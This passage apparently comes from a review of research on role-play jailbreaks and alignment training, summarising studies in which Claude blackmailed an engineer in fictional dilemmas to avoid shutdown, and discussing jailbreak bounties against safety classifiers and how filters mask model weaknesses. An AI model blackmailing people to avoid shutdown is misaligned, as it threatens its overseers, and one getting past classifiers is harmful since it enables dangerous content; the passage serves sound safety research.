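The clearest evidence that reasons can carry over to very different situations comes from outside jailbreak research. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which Claude could reach a goal by doing something wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of cases.

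They first trained the model on about 10,000 dilemmas that closely resembled the test and in which the assistant behaved well, but the rate fell only to 15 per cent. When they rewrote the training answers to include more reasoning about why the wrong action was wrong, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

Next they tried conversations in which a *user* faced a dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. These looked quite unlike the test, where the model itself had to act, but they produced the same improvement with roughly one twenty-eighth as much text. The model also did better than those trained on test-like cases in a broader audit of its behaviour. The improvement depended on the quality of the advice. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to match its constitution, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent.

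Misbehaviour was more common when the AI in the dilemma had a name other than Claude, as one would expect if good behaviour belongs partly to a particular character. Training on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehaviour, even though the stories weren't about blackmail or similar situations. In one experiment, a mixture of these stories and documents about Claude's constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Developers may therefore be able to improve the other characters a model plays, as well as its default one. But the improved characters were AI systems, and a model playing a fictional criminal might still behave like a criminal.

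Kutasov and colleagues also varied the prompts in the model's harmlessness training. They kept the users' harmful requests the same but added unused tools and more elaborate system prompts. Some of these system prompts described a scenario where helping would be acceptable, which is close to a professional role-play. This variety made the model improve faster on the dilemmas, but the researchers don't report whether the model also got better at resisting role-play jailbreaks.

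They consider training on specific cases sensible for a narrow problem, such as a weakness to one particular jailbreak. By that standard, a developer should train directly against DAN, whose wording is known, and look for broader methods against role-play in general. Treating every story that gets past the refusals as a separate flaw would repeat the mistake they made with the dilemmas, where fixing the test cases did little to improve behaviour elsewhere.

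Seven months later, Lindsey, at the same company, was less hopeful. He wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious method generalised badly, and their successes cover a limited set of tests. Still, Lindsey was writing after Anthropic had used the better methods on several generations of models, and his judgement would fit Franco's finding that Fable 5.1 resisted persuasion less well than Fable 5. Neither source reports a test of role-play jailbreaks. Lindsey was explaining a team's priorities, so his statement is an informed opinion, not an experimental result.

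Generalisation is hard to predict partly because the same examples can teach different lessons. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of their values before giving them ordinary alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed. Similarly, the same hundred refused role-plays might teach one model to be wary of fiction and another to keep dangerous details out of whatever it writes. A developer who counted only the refusals would not see the difference.

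Other recent work gives broader grounds for optimism. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods to reduce ten problems, including compliance with jailbreaks. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour on one processor and tried to improve the model's scores. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

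So training can improve a model's behaviour beyond the tests a developer optimises for. The improvements may not extend to every framing, because a model's average score on jailbreaks can rise a good deal while it remains weak to one kind of story. Cheap automated research would make it practical to run the missing experiment many times, leaving a different family of framings out of training each time.

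### Filters around the model

Developers can also reduce harmful answers by adding filters, which don't change how the model itself responds to role-play. These filters are usually separate models, each with one narrow task. Input classifiers check users' messages, and output classifiers check the model's answers.

An output classifier could be especially useful against role-play. The user's instructions to stay in character apply to the chat model, and the classifier can check for dangerous content without following them. It may also catch cases where the model's output starts out harmless and becomes dangerous later. An input classifier is easier to mislead because it checks only the prompt. Llama Guard 3, for example, missed most of the persuasion prompts in the study by Zhao and colleagues.

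Filters can hide a model's weaknesses from outside testers. Suppose one company's model gives harmful help in 20 per cent of role-plays, but an output classifier blocks 95 per cent of those answers. Another company's model gives harmful help in 1 per cent and has no classifier. Both products let through harmful answers 1 per cent of the time:

0.20 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.01

Only the second company's model has learned to handle role-play. If someone bypassed the first company's classifier, that product's rate could rise to 20 per cent. Timm and colleagues tested complete products, so their results have the same problem.

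Developers test these filters separately. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describe bug bounties between April and September 2026 that offered rewards for jailbreaks that got past its classifiers for biological weapons. Anthropic also built an automated system to look for such jailbreaks, aiming to match or exceed the combined findings of everyone in the bounty programme, and announced in October that it had met this goal. The system should help Anthropic find gaps in the classifiers, but when a classifier blocks a prompt, the test doesn't show what the model would have written.

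To tell whether a change in training improved the model itself, testers need access to the model with its filters switched off, or at least a record of which component stopped each reply. They could then give the same role-plays to versions of the model from before and after the change and compare the results.
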